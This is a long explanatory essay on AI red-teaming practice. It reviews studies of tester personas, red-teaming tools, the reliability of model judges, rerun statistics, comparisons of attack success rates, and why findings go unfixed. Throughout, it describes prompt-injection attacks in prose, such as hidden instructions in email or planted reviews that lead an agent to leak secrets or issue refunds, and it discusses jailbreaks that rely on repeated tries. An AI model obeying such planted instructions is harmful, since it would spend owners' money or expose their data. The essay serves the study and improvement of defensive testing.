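That advice is sensible, but the correlations only weakly support it. Someone who edits a prompt nine times has more chances to succeed than someone who edits it three times, and writing another persona uses up part of the 30 minutes. The paper also seems inconsistent about one participant. It says they had no successful attacks, then describes one a few paragraphs later. The two passages may use different definitions of success, but with only 11 participants, changing one result could noticeably alter the correlations.

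Participants were also more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote their personas in the first person. Ten of the 11 described themselves at least once, and one kept pulling back because writing "I" felt "too close". A company that asks its testers to imagine themselves as attackers might therefore get milder attacks than one that lets them invent a character, such as a spy.

The trial can't show that personas work better than the other methods. Every participant used personas last, after 20 minutes of practice, and the researchers recruited participants through their own network. Several of the researchers work at Apple, which supported the project. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and the small sample, and describe their numerical findings as hypotheses for later studies to test.

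Participants also had reservations. One said most of the rewritten prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Three wanted to add real cases from incidents their companies had already recorded, and two saw the tool as a cheap substitute when no human tester was available. In these accounts the tool is a useful assistant, which is close to how participant 7 used ChatGPT.

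Deng and colleagues also discuss what might stop companies from using such a tool, though they rely more on earlier research than on what the 11 participants reported. Red teaming competes for time with product releases, and staff from policy or product teams may not know the technical vocabulary. They suggest using personas that a company's marketing or user-research staff have already written. This could bring into the testing some of the knowledge of users that the Chinese study found was usually missing. But marketing personas describe the customers a company hopes to attract, who may not be the people its product harms.

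### What the available tools can do

A review of 23 tools by CSET, the Georgetown research group, helps explain why testers found that tools did not match their needs. The review dates from August 2025 or later, since it cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. Eighteen of the tools could run tests on a model directly, and the other five could only help a tester, for instance by generating prompts.

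The reviewer found that most of the 18 tools ran a fixed series of prompts through a fixed process. Some came ready to use with their own prompts. Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a typical example and focuses on prompt injection. (One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had wondered whether prompt injection was already dying out by the end of 2022.) Such tools are convenient and can run many tests at once, but they may miss failures that develop over a conversation. They also go out of date unless someone maintains them, and many had no active developer.

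Other tools run tests but don't supply the prompts. One of these, Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, can test many kinds of system, but the team has to write code for any custom test. This suits engineers, but a psychologist at the therapy-app company might know exactly which conversations to try and be unable to set them up. Some tools have a graphical interface that needs less technical skill, though the reviewer found that these could be rigid and awkward for large amounts of data.

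CSET compares red-teaming to a bank hiring people to test its security. If the bank gives them lockpicks, it will learn about its locks, but not whether a stranger could talk an employee into opening the vault. Red-teaming tools likewise suit some threat models better than others. Participant 10's tool may have been good but unsuited to his company's problems.

Some tools let people take part in the attack directly, but many more, such as PyRIT, use one AI system to attack another and adapt the attack to the target's replies. CSET is cautious about this because generative AI "struggles with creativity". Practitioners who tried PersonaTeaming were often surprised by what it wrote, which seems to be evidence against that concern. But they also had to edit its prompts, and a suggestion that is new to one tester may already be known in the field. Some participants distrusted automated judging,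 yet more than half of the tools that run tests also used a model judge, and none had a built-in way for people to score replies.

The reviewer found the tools through contacts in the red-teaming community and compared their features. The review doesn't measure how many real flaws each tool finds, so it can't settle whether participant 8's complaint about low performance still applies.

Companies that sell automation make stronger claims. Dreadnode, for example, claims its product cuts weeks of red teaming to hours. The saving depends on which part of the work the software speeds up. Suppose a project takes two days to plan, ten to run the attacks and five to check the results. If software cuts the attacks to two hours, the project still takes just over seven days. It may take longer if the software produces ten times as many results for people to check.

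### Testing systems that act

An agent that issues a refund during a test has spent the shop's money, whereas a chatbot that insults a tester in a private session has probably harmed nobody else. The team also has to check both what the agent wrote and what it did, since it could apologise that refunds are unavailable and issue one anyway.

AI agents can cause harm with or without an attacker, and the two cases need different tests. CSET gives the example of an AI office assistant that can read and send email and open private company data. An attacker might hide instructions in an email that get the assistant to send out the company's secrets. A tool that tests for this won't fully show whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure while working for a well-meaning employee. To test for that, the tester has to give the assistant ordinary tasks and watch what it does.

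The order of events matters even more than it does in a conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues use the term "compositional risk" for actions that are harmless one at a time but cause a problem together. The shop's chatbot might change a delivery address, mark a parcel as lost and send a replacement. Each is a normal service, and a tester who checked them separately would approve all three, but together they could send free goods to a stranger.

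A team can reduce the danger by testing in a copy of the shop, with invented customers and a payment system that records refunds without paying them. It can block connections to anything outside the copy, limit how many actions the agent may take and have someone ready to stop it. But the copy has to be realistic. If it holds 50 reviews and the real shop has 100,000, the chatbot may behave differently in each. Each connection the team adds for realism is another way a test could reach a real customer.

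Tests on systems in use have already had visible effects. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed explained prompt injection to someone who had shown him a website that generated illustrated children's stories. After they tried the attack, the site produced pictures of people being beheaded. An agent with access to email or payments could do more damage than this site, which could only make stories and pictures.

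The company interviews leave this part of the work unclear. Participant 8's team paused the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, but Ren and colleagues don't say whether anyone depended on the sensors or how the team restarted them. None of the interview questions they list is about agents or how to contain a test.

The dataset study could have included people who worked on interactive agents, but its interviewees mostly discussed harmful text. Ji and Shea-Blymyer mention that agents are harder to evaluate. To learn how companies handle this, an interviewer could start by asking what a test agent can access, who is watching it and whether a test has ever affected a real system.

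## Judging whether the system failed

Some failures are easy to score. If the shop's chatbot pays a refund to a tester who planted a review, the refund will appear in the payment records. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses software to count the violations that can be verified mechanically. A model judge, a language model that decides whether another model's output is a failure, reviews the remaining runs. But much of what red teamers collect is text, and whether a comic sketch is offensive, for example, can't be checked against a record.

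### What counts as harmful

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the dataset makers they interviewed often struggled to decide whether an attack had worked. For example, a model asked how to build a bomb might give invented instructions. The safeguard has failed, because the model should have refused, but nobody could build a bomb from the answer.

Researchers disagree about how to score such a reply. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of model judges, annotators counted it as harmful because they rated whether the model had complied, not whether the instructions would work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red teams for stopping as soon as harmful content appears and rarely asking what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. Both approaches are reasonable, since the first checks whether a safeguard holds and the second checks how much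 damage a failure could do, but they can produce very different failure counts from the same replies.

Whether the system failed can also depend on the law. Two interviewees couldn't say whether a model that supplies Ed Sheeran's lyrics on request has violated copyright. Another was unsure how to score prompts about smoking weed, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. The language and the user matter too. An explanation from the shop's chatbot of how to open a childproof bottle helps a customer with arthritis but endangers a six-year-old.

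Some replies also contain both a success and a failure. For example, a model may refuse at first and then give the harmful answer anyway, so a reviewer who reads only the first sentence will record a refusal.

### Keyword lists, model judges and people

Most teams can't read everything they collect. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. At a minute each, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read them. Another said human evaluators were too hard to recruit to include at every step.

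Interviewees therefore automated much of the scoring. One read some of the outputs himself, looked for patterns and wrote instructions for a stronger language model to apply to the rest. Another combined three evaluators: a keyword search, a published judge called StrongREJECT and one he had built. He knew the keyword search produced many false positives and false negatives, and hoped evaluators with different criteria would make up for one another's weaknesses.

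One interviewee worried more about a model judge's inconsistency than about how often it was wrong, since StrongREJECT could give the same prompt different scores. A company that blocks releases above a certain score could then pass a model one day and fail it the next. Another interviewee complained that good judges are expensive and that researchers adopt judges without first testing them on the task. Teams that rely on an outside company's model can also lose access to it. OpenAI cut off one interviewee's laboratory for violating its terms of use, because the red-teaming work involved generating and evaluating harmful content.

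Most interviewees trusted human evaluators more than models, but only eight of the 22 reported using them. Their annotators included students, colleagues and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Most had no particular criteria for choosing annotators. The one who used Mechanical Turk worried that anonymous workers might rush their work to earn money. Even careful annotators may need a specialist's help with technical replies.

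### An accurate judge and a misleading rate

Even an accurate judge can greatly exaggerate a low failure rate. For example, if 20 of a team's 1,000 attempts produce harmful replies, a judge that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 18 harmful replies and 49 harmless ones. The measured failure rate would be 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%.

| | Replies | Judge flags | Judge passes |
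|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Safe | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 933 |

The team reports a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and only 18 of the 67 reported failures are real. Yet the judge classified 949 of the 1,000 replies correctly (94.9%). A judge that passed every reply would catch no failures but be 98% accurate, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge when failures are rare.

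In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, give the general formula:

reported rate = (catch rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

A team that knows how often its judge errs can work backwards, using a correction described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

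Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which is 0.02, or the correct 2%.

In practice, the team has to estimate both error rates from replies that people have labelled. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, a check on 200 of them could easily put that rate anywhere from 2% to 8% by chance. The corrected failure rate could then come out anywhere from zero to about 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes more unstable as the judge gets worse. When failures are this rare, it would be simpler to have people read all 67 flagged replies. They would find the 18 real failures among them and miss only the two that the judge had passed.

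### How accurate are model judges?

Several recent studies checked their own judges against human labels, and their results suggest the example is realistic. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents that remember earlier conversations, *SARSteer* (2025) tested models that take spoken input, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested how a request's time setting and language affect safety.

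| Study | Replies checked | People found harmful | Judge flagged | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 177 | 287 | 112 | 2 |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 186 | 226 | 43 | 3 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | About 195 | About 179 | 10 | 26 |

In the first study, the failure rate was 34% by the judge's count and 21% by the human annotator's. In the second, all 43 false alarms were replies in which the model refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something safer. The judge flagged them because of their topic. A developer who made refusals more helpful could therefore raise the measured failure rate.

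In the third study, the judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms because most of the replies were harmful. The published figures imply that it missed about 13% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The apparent contrast with the earlier findings therefore comes partly from the mix of replies.

The strongest evidence for distrust comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers attacked four openly available models and had people label 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT, one of the interviewee's three evaluators, had flagged as harmful. The labellers judged 5,205 (78%) harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

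Model judges may do better than a coin toss on a more typical set of replies. The researchers left out every reply that StrongREJECT had judged harmless, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would score correctly. One of the attacks also tried each request up to 10,000 times. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a judge would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies, and the attack would count as a success. The finding is therefore most relevant to teams that run huge numbers of automated attacks and stop at the first reply the judge flags.

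The study also casts doubt on the interviewee's hope that several evaluators would correct one another. For some kinds of request, its judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. By contrast, the three judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) gave the same label only about 22% of the time, though two of them were small models.

Model judges do better on narrow questions. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), they matched the final human labels 88% to 90% of the time on two tasks, about as often as two human annotators matched each other. The larger task had 200 items, but the smaller one had only 35 security reviews, so its result is less certain.

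How consistently LLM judges score replies also depends on the type of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same replies in six languages. The judges were more consistent about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance, and cultural sensitivity was among the criteria they scored least reliably. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. This disagreement is partly about policy, and a company could reduce it by telling the judge what the company's products may do.

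The same study shows why a high agreement figure can mislead. One judge's safety verdicts on advice matched across languages almost 99% of the time, but nearly all its verdicts were the same. Correcting for the agreement expected by chance lowered the score to 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers had no human labels, so they could measure how consistent the verdicts were but not how accurate.

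*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for agents that carry out transactions over several turns, and found that the judge caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one case the judge reported no failures at all. This may be the most worrying result for a shop whose chatbot handles refunds, because a shop that relied on such a judge could see a clean record while customers were getting the wrong refunds.

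The practitioners were therefore right to want model judges tested on the task before anyone relies on them. But the studies don't support rejecting model judges altogether. Some were nearly as reliable as a person, and others made errors that a team could find by reading the flagged replies. The audits used different models, instructions and samples, so they can't provide a single accuracy figure for model judges.

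### People disagree too

Most of these audits use human labels as the standard, but people can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' harm ratings differed by as much as 100 points when the same dangerous content was worded differently. If annotators react to alarming words instead of meaning, they make much the same mistake as the judge that flagged helpful refusals.

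For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 replies as safe, harmful or ambiguous. After settling their disagreements, they still left 108 (45%) as ambiguous, often because the model had partly complied. GPT-4o agreed with them on 103 of the 132 clear cases (78%). They had chosen many of the replies because automated judges disagreed on them, so ordinary replies would probably have been easier to judge. But forcing the 108 ambiguous replies into "safe" or "harmful" would have made the results look more certain than they were.

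Before starting, a team can deal with some of this by writing down how to score partial compliance and having two people label the same sample. If the two labelers often disagree, a better model judge won't solve the problem, because the team hasn't yet decided what counts as a failure.

### Ten clean reruns

Scoring is also hard because a language model's output is usually partly random. Several of the interviewees' attacks produced a harmful reply once and failed when repeated.

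Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this on four small open models. Larsen gave each model 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, which fits the interviewees' trouble with song lyrics. Prompts about self-harm were the most stable, although there were only 15 of them.

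Even with the temperature at zero, which should make a model choose the most likely word each time, the verdict on one model changed for 81 prompts. The judge alone caused at least nine of those changes. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

This variation makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the shop's chatbot has a fault that appears in 1% of runs. An engineer changes something, and the tester reruns the attack ten times without seeing the fault. If the change did nothing, the chance of ten clean runs is still 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ten clean runs are therefore almost no evidence that the change worked, even though they sound convincing.

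In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a fault appears in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 runs, the tester needs about 300,000. Kaur works for a security company's research group, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The calculation assumes that the runs are roughly independent, and a tester who keeps sending the same prompt learns only about that prompt.

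Improving an attack before using it to check a repair can save hundreds of runs. If the tester finds a version of the planted review that triggers a refund half the time, and the repair has changed nothing, ten clean reruns in a row would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 tries.

### Comparing attack success rates

Most of the interviewees saw red teaming as a search and emphasised attack success rate, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report little direct criticism of it. The interviewees mostly questioned what goes into the rate, such as how to count an attack that works only sometimes or a reply that looks more dangerous than it is. One also said that many attack methods capture only narrow behaviours.

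Chouldechova and colleagues go further and argue that many published comparisons of success rates are meaningless. One study they examined reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 chances to produce a harmful reply to each request, while the older one had only its single final reply. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The new method may still be better, but the difference between these two rates doesn't establish that it is.

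They also sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with the temperature turned up, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as harmful. The best sophisticated jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Much of the jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repetition. Repetition also explains why the hypothetical shop's chatbot has a refund rate of 7% for one attempt and 77% for 20.

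The scoring rule can also show a difference between systems that fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge reports a failure rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if, for instance, it catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe replies, but catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe replies. To compare systems fairly, a team therefore has to check the judge's errors on each one, even when it uses the same judge for both.

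Teams also can't compare their success rates if they had different threat models. In one set of supposedly harmful prompts, the researchers found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could reasonably answer. Of ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they thought only one clearly did. A model that answered them all would score terribly without necessarily having done much wrong. Two teams can compare their rates only if they imitate similar attackers with similar goals, allow the same number of attempts, use the same scoring rule and have judges that make similar errors.

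The same conditions apply when one team compares its results over time. If the shop's testers find 14 failures in January and 40 in June, the chatbot may have got worse, or the testers may have learned new attacks, hired someone who speaks Portuguese or started using a stricter judge. The Technology Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts (50%) than in 10 million (0.005%). The coalition's members have an interest in making large failure counts look less alarming, but they are right that punishing companies for high counts would discourage them from looking hard for failures.

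The shop could find out what changed by running January's tests on June's chatbot with the same judge and number of attempts. If the old tests still produce about 14 failures, the increase probably came from better testing. Based on a workshop it held in December 2024, CSET also suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards. This would show how much the safeguards help against the attacks used in the test.

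Some findings don't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers often only want to show that a failure is possible. If a planted review triggers a refund once and the payment records confirm it, the shop has a flaw to fix, even if nobody knows how often the attack would work.

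## Reporting findings and getting them fixed

A tester who finds that the shop's chatbot obeys planted reviews still has to get someone to fix it. That is harder once the product is finished. Most of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed started late, 11 after developers had built the software and four just before release.

Those two figures add up to 15, the number of main participants, so if the groups don't overlap, nobody described testing that began earlier. Participant 14's company did, however, involve psychologists from the mock-up stage of its therapy app. Late testing isn't always the result of bad planning. Five of the 15 were university researchers, and a researcher who attacks somebody else's model has to wait until it exists. Some large developers allow much more time for testing. Of the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, two involved six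 or seven months of red teaming before the model's release.

### Why late findings meet resistance

If the shop's tester had raised the refund problem while the chatbot was still a plan, the team could have decided in one meeting to let the chatbot request refunds but not issue them. After the chatbot is built, the same decision requires writing an approval screen, training staff to use it and perhaps moving an announced launch date.

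Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational resistance" for cases in which a serious finding calls for a substantial change and people in the organisation refuse to make it, either openly or by delaying. The researchers attribute this to the money already spent on development and to a view of the red team as disruptive, because its findings cast doubt on senior people's decisions.

The money the shop has already spent on its refund system shouldn't affect the decision, because it is gone whether or not the shop keeps the system. But a manager can reasonably weigh the future costs of rebuilding and a delayed launch against the likely losses from fraud. A manager who refuses a repair may have made that comparison or may be defending an old decision, and the tester who files the report often can't tell which.

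To explain the second reason, the researchers compare red teaming to disruptive technologies, which Clayton Christensen argued established companies struggle to adopt because they threaten existing business. His example was the hydraulic excavator, which displaced cable-operated machines. The comparison is loose, because hydraulic excavators eventually made money for the companies that sold them, whereas a red team mainly prevents losses. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of direct profit makes the work easy to sideline.

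### The weather software

The main example is Participant 8's account of testing the weather-prediction software. His team produced false reports of weather disasters and made them entertaining. The leaders who reviewed the reports at first thought the material might work as social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. Various leaders then hinted that the team's approach was "unsustainable". The team had also found the flaw that the defenders couldn't repair, which was in the system behind the software.

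Ren and colleagues interpret the anger as a reaction to that flaw. But in the passage they quote, which they shortened in several places, the order to stop comes after the false disaster reports and before any mention of the flaw. A leader might sensibly stop a team from writing amusing storm warnings in case one reached the public, but that would not explain why, in participant 8's words, the leaders wanted the blue team to win. The researchers also call the angry people leaders in one place and clients in another. A client that halts a test is rejecting work it paid for, whereas a contractor's own boss may be trying to keep the client happy.

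On the fifth day of a test, Participant 7's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on". This kind of pressure may do more damage than an order to stop. A halted test leaves an obvious gap in the record, but if testers hold back, their report will look the same as one on a system that withstood a real attack.

Participant 11 said there was a running joke at the fashion app that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The app's first results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure but also meant the company had to improve the app to sell it there. Her team's findings probably carried more weight because Apple could refuse the app. Participants 7 and 8 don't mention anyone outside their projects who had that power.

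### Would testing earlier help?

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. They expect early findings to be easier to act on, and colleagues to be less likely to see testers as troublemakers while the design is still changing. They also cite Lucaj and colleagues, who suggest continuing after release. According to the Technology Coalition, this is useful because monitoring a released product can reveal new attacks and safeguards that have weakened as the model and its connections changed, which testers can use in the next round.

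Testing at every stage would take more staff time. Suppose one round of testing at the shop takes five days. Testing the design, the prototype, the finished chatbot and the released version would take 20 days instead of five. If finding the refund flaw early saves 30 days of rebuilding, the 15 extra days are justified only if there is at least a 50% chance that such a flaw exists and that an early round finds it. Counting the money lost to fraud would lower that threshold, and so would a shorter first round, since testing a design may need only a meeting. But the shop might switch to another model before launch, which would make some early results useless. Testers would also spend more time with developers, which participant 5 thought made the testers' attacks predictable.

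The Chinese study can't show whether the remedy works, because it doesn't compare projects that tested early with projects that tested late. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues also recommend planning tests from the start in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), for which they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. An engineer who worked on a healthcare speech system said a team should have its evaluation tools in place before it starts building features.

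A data scientist in the same study first lists the events a product must never cause, then turns them into requirements. Each test checks specific requirements, so a failed test shows which one the product has broken. At the shop, "never pay a refund without an employee's approval" could be a requirement before anyone writes code. Both people found early planning useful, but they were describing their own methods, and nobody measured whether their products caused less harm. Researchers could test the idea by following similar products, some tested early and some late, and counting how many findings led to a repair.

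### Four things a report should contain

Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners and identified four things that practitioners agreed a red-teaming report needs: the threat model, details of the method, the harms the testers elicited, and information somebody can use to reduce those harms. Their abstract doesn't give the number of practitioners who mentioned each one. The work has had little outside scrutiny so far, since AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026) publishes posters as submitted.

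Without the threat model, a reader may apply a report's results to the wrong danger. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* points out that its two tests of an office assistant, one with an attacker and one with a well-meaning employee, differ in the people involved, what counts as harm and the consequences. If a report said only that the assistant had passed, the reader wouldn't know which test it had passed.

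Here is how the shop's tester might report the planted reviews.

| Part | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A dishonest customer with an ordinary account posts a review containing hidden instructions, to get a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The shop loses the price of the order. |
| Method | On 12 and 13 January, one tester used a copy of the shop with invented customers and the current version of the chatbot. She posted 200 versions of the review, tried each once and counted a success when a refund appeared in the payment records. She tested only English text. |
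| Harms elicited | Fourteen attempts (7%) produced refunds, worth $560 in total. All 14 reviews imitated a note from the shop's staff. The full wording is in a restricted file. |
| Information for mitigation | The chatbot reads reviews and can pay refunds without approval. The payments team should make the payment system reject any refund that an employee hasn't approved. The tester will then run the 14 successful reviews 20 times each, along with 50 new ones. The head of payments decides whether the chatbot can launch. |

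An engineer could start work from this table without a meeting, and an executive could see what the flaw might cost. Someone reading it a year later will know that nobody tried reviews in Portuguese. The last row also answers some of the questions that Feffer and colleagues list for planning and reporting red-teaming exercises, such as who is in charge of the repair and how it will be checked. People can easily agree with a recommendation and then forget it if nobody is named to carry it out and no retest is planned.

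The format works better for a refund attack than for some other findings. If someone in distress found the therapy app's replies cold, the tester could describe the person, the conversation and the reaction, but might have little idea what the engineers should change.

### Why there is no standard

Ji and Shea-Blymyer say current reports are inconsistent because red teaming depends heavily on context and produces a lot of qualitative evidence. Reports also have different readers. Participant 9 wrote for other departments in his company, a contractor writes for a client, and an academic writes for other researchers. Each can leave out what their readers already know.

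Testers don't agree on what to report as a flaw. At a public event at DEF CON in 2024, the organisers counted behaviour as a flaw if it significantly violated the model card, the developer's description of what a model is for and how it performs. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, participants also had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad output. Shea-Blymyer won that competition before he and Ji published their interview findings.

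The event's rules make reports easier to compare and discourage people from submitting one lucky result, but they could exclude serious problems. If a model card doesn't mention refunds, a tester has nothing to measure an unwanted refund against. A flaw that appears in 1% of attempts might also be excluded, even though a thief who keeps trying could profit from it.

Participants in CSET's December 2024 workshop agreed that the field had no best practices for this kind of testing. CSET suggested that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collect and publish some, or at least keep bringing people together to agree on them. A common format would not improve the testing, but it would show readers what had been tested. If Participant 13 had filled in all four parts of a report about his list of forbidden words, readers would have seen that he tested nothing else.

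### What companies publish

Outsiders usually see much less than a red team's report contains. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review covered six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at a DEF CON event. Only half came with examples of harmful output. Every exercise uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers of publicly available models often gave no details of their fixes, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the problems had been dealt with.

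All the models went ahead, but a company has little reason to publish a report on a model it abandons, so the review might have missed such cases. Some of the flaws may also have been minor or fixable. Even so, the researchers warn that an internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend stopping a release, while an external team that is willing to recommend it usually can't enforce it. They suggest mixed teams and some way of publishing the recommendations and the company's response.

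Companies have several reasons to publish little. A description of a working attack helps attackers, and CSET accepts that details of testing methods may also be commercially sensitive. Ren and colleagues add the risk to a company's reputation. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's warning that treating red teaming as an audit may make people share less about possible weaknesses. Developers who expect to be marked down for every flaw have a reason not to mention their concerns about a system.

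Participants 15 and 16, both university researchers, said that academic red teamers often take findings directly to the regulators of the models. Ren and colleagues found that companies largely avoid this. Academic red teamers risk less by doing so, since a regulator who acts on their findings won't delay a product of their own.

Making companies legally liable for harm might encourage them to test more thoroughly. CSET doubts that it would make them more open, because they have no general duty to reveal how they test. It could even make them more secretive, because a written finding could later become evidence that the company had known about a danger.

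These reasons justify withholding only some details. The shop could publish its threat model, the number of attempts and the languages it didn't test without printing the 14 successful reviews. Feffer and colleagues argue that reports should name important risks that the team knowingly left untested. They also think companies could safely publish the full cost of an exercise, which none of the six did. Outside groups could then judge whether they could afford similar work.

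CSET also thinks AI developers could learn from computer security, where public disclosure of flaws is routine. At the time of the 2024 review, Anthropic was piloting a related process for sharing its findings with the people who needed to know. Security researchers commonly tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish once a repair is available. This order may be harder to follow for a jailbreak, because the developer may only ever reduce how often it works, and other companies' models may have the same weakness.

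### Results that nobody can use

Even people who receive a full report may not act on it. Seventeen of the 19 product builders in the 2026 study had trouble turning test results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap". Most worked with models that other companies had trained, and they tested complete products, so their position resembles the shop's. The interviews, held between February and May 2025, were mainly about whether a product worked well, though some of the builders also used red teaming.

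Developers couldn't always tell from a test result what to change. A team that built a chatbot for training support tested it with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this and accepted that they needed to respond. But they couldn't work out from her reaction whether the problem was the chatbot's tone, the personality they had given it or the length of its answers.

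Other results were precise but hard to trace to a cause. A product may combine a language model with a search system, a set of instructions and several adjustable settings. The data scientist who worked from lists of unacceptable events said the fault sometimes lay in "the combination of these six things", and his team then had to develop separate tests to find it. A designer of a system for municipal services similarly complained that a product that scores 4.6 out of ten is difficult to improve if nobody knows the reason for the score.

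At another company, nobody had decided what to do about a bad result. A researcher there asked what the team would do if its product scored 0.5 for groundedness (how well its answers stuck to the documents it was given). The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead them to withdraw the product. Feffer and colleagues address this in their list of questions by asking for a threshold of acceptable risk before testing begins. The shop could agree in advance not to launch if even one planted review produces an unapproved refund.

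The data scientist described presenting problems late in development and being told, "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." He said the team was then left with known faults that nobody would ever pay to fix.

Red teams would help with some of these problems if their reports narrowed down the cause of a failure and named who should repair it. But participant 8's finding about the weather software was already specific, and the defenders still couldn't fix it. A manager may also understand a report and still not want to delay a launch.

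Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time, measure the effect and keep a record. This is a good way to start, but it can miss faults that involve several parts at once. For a product with six settings that have two options each, changing one setting at a time takes six tests, but there are 64 possible combinations. A stricter instruction and a new filter might work only when used together. Keeping records would at least stop the team from repeating a failed repair, though only six of the 19 interviewees described keeping and sharing such records.

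Getting a problem fixed also takes persuasion. The researcher who asked about groundedness called her work "95% communication". Ren and colleagues note that designers sometimes win support for an ethical concern by presenting it as a business concern, using what they know about customers. Red teamers are less able to do this because few of them have contact with users. The shop's tester has an advantage because a finance director will probably care more about "$560 in two days" than about an attack success rate of 7%.

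Another suggestion is for the people who find problems to work more closely with the people who fix them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls this "violet teaming" and presents it partly as a response to the worry that red teaming can become a performance that does little to reduce risk. Participants 9 and 11 already worked roughly this way. Working together should make fixes quicker, but it won't change the mind of a manager who has rejected a fix.

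### Which problems are peculiar to AI?

Red teams that test ordinary computer systems have some of the same problems. Taguchi, Matsumoto and colleagues interviewed security professionals about conventional exercises and presented the results in a 2025 poster, *Understanding the Challenges in Red Team Exercises from Multiple Stakeholder Perspectives*. They found that the groups involved had different levels of motivation, people lacked skills and knowledge of attacks, and some tasks were difficult to automate. So Participant 7's boss might have behaved much the same way if the product had contained no AI.

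The conventional exercises typically had a third group, a coordination team that oversaw the attackers and defenders. Ren and colleagues don't describe one in the Chinese projects. With an independent coordinator, participant 7 could have reported his boss's hint to someone with no stake in the result. But Taguchi and colleagues found gaps in motivation even in exercises with a coordination team, so adding one wouldn't necessarily settle the conflict.

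*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming should be treated as a specialised form of security red teaming, so that it can use the older field's more mature methods. This makes sense for planning an exercise and for finding flaws in the software around a model, but fixing the model itself is less like ordinary security work. A programmer can often show that correcting a faulty line of code has stopped a particular attack, whereas a model trained to ignore planted refund requests may still obey a few wordings of them.

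CSET recommends testing regularly, because the results of a single exercise apply only to the model as it was that day. It also suggests measuring how much testers have to change a successful prompt to get past each new version of the safeguards. One such measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. If the planted review from January works in June after the tester changes three letters, the repair was probably superficial. A larger number is harder to interpret, since an attacker with a language model can rewrite a whole paragraph in seconds.

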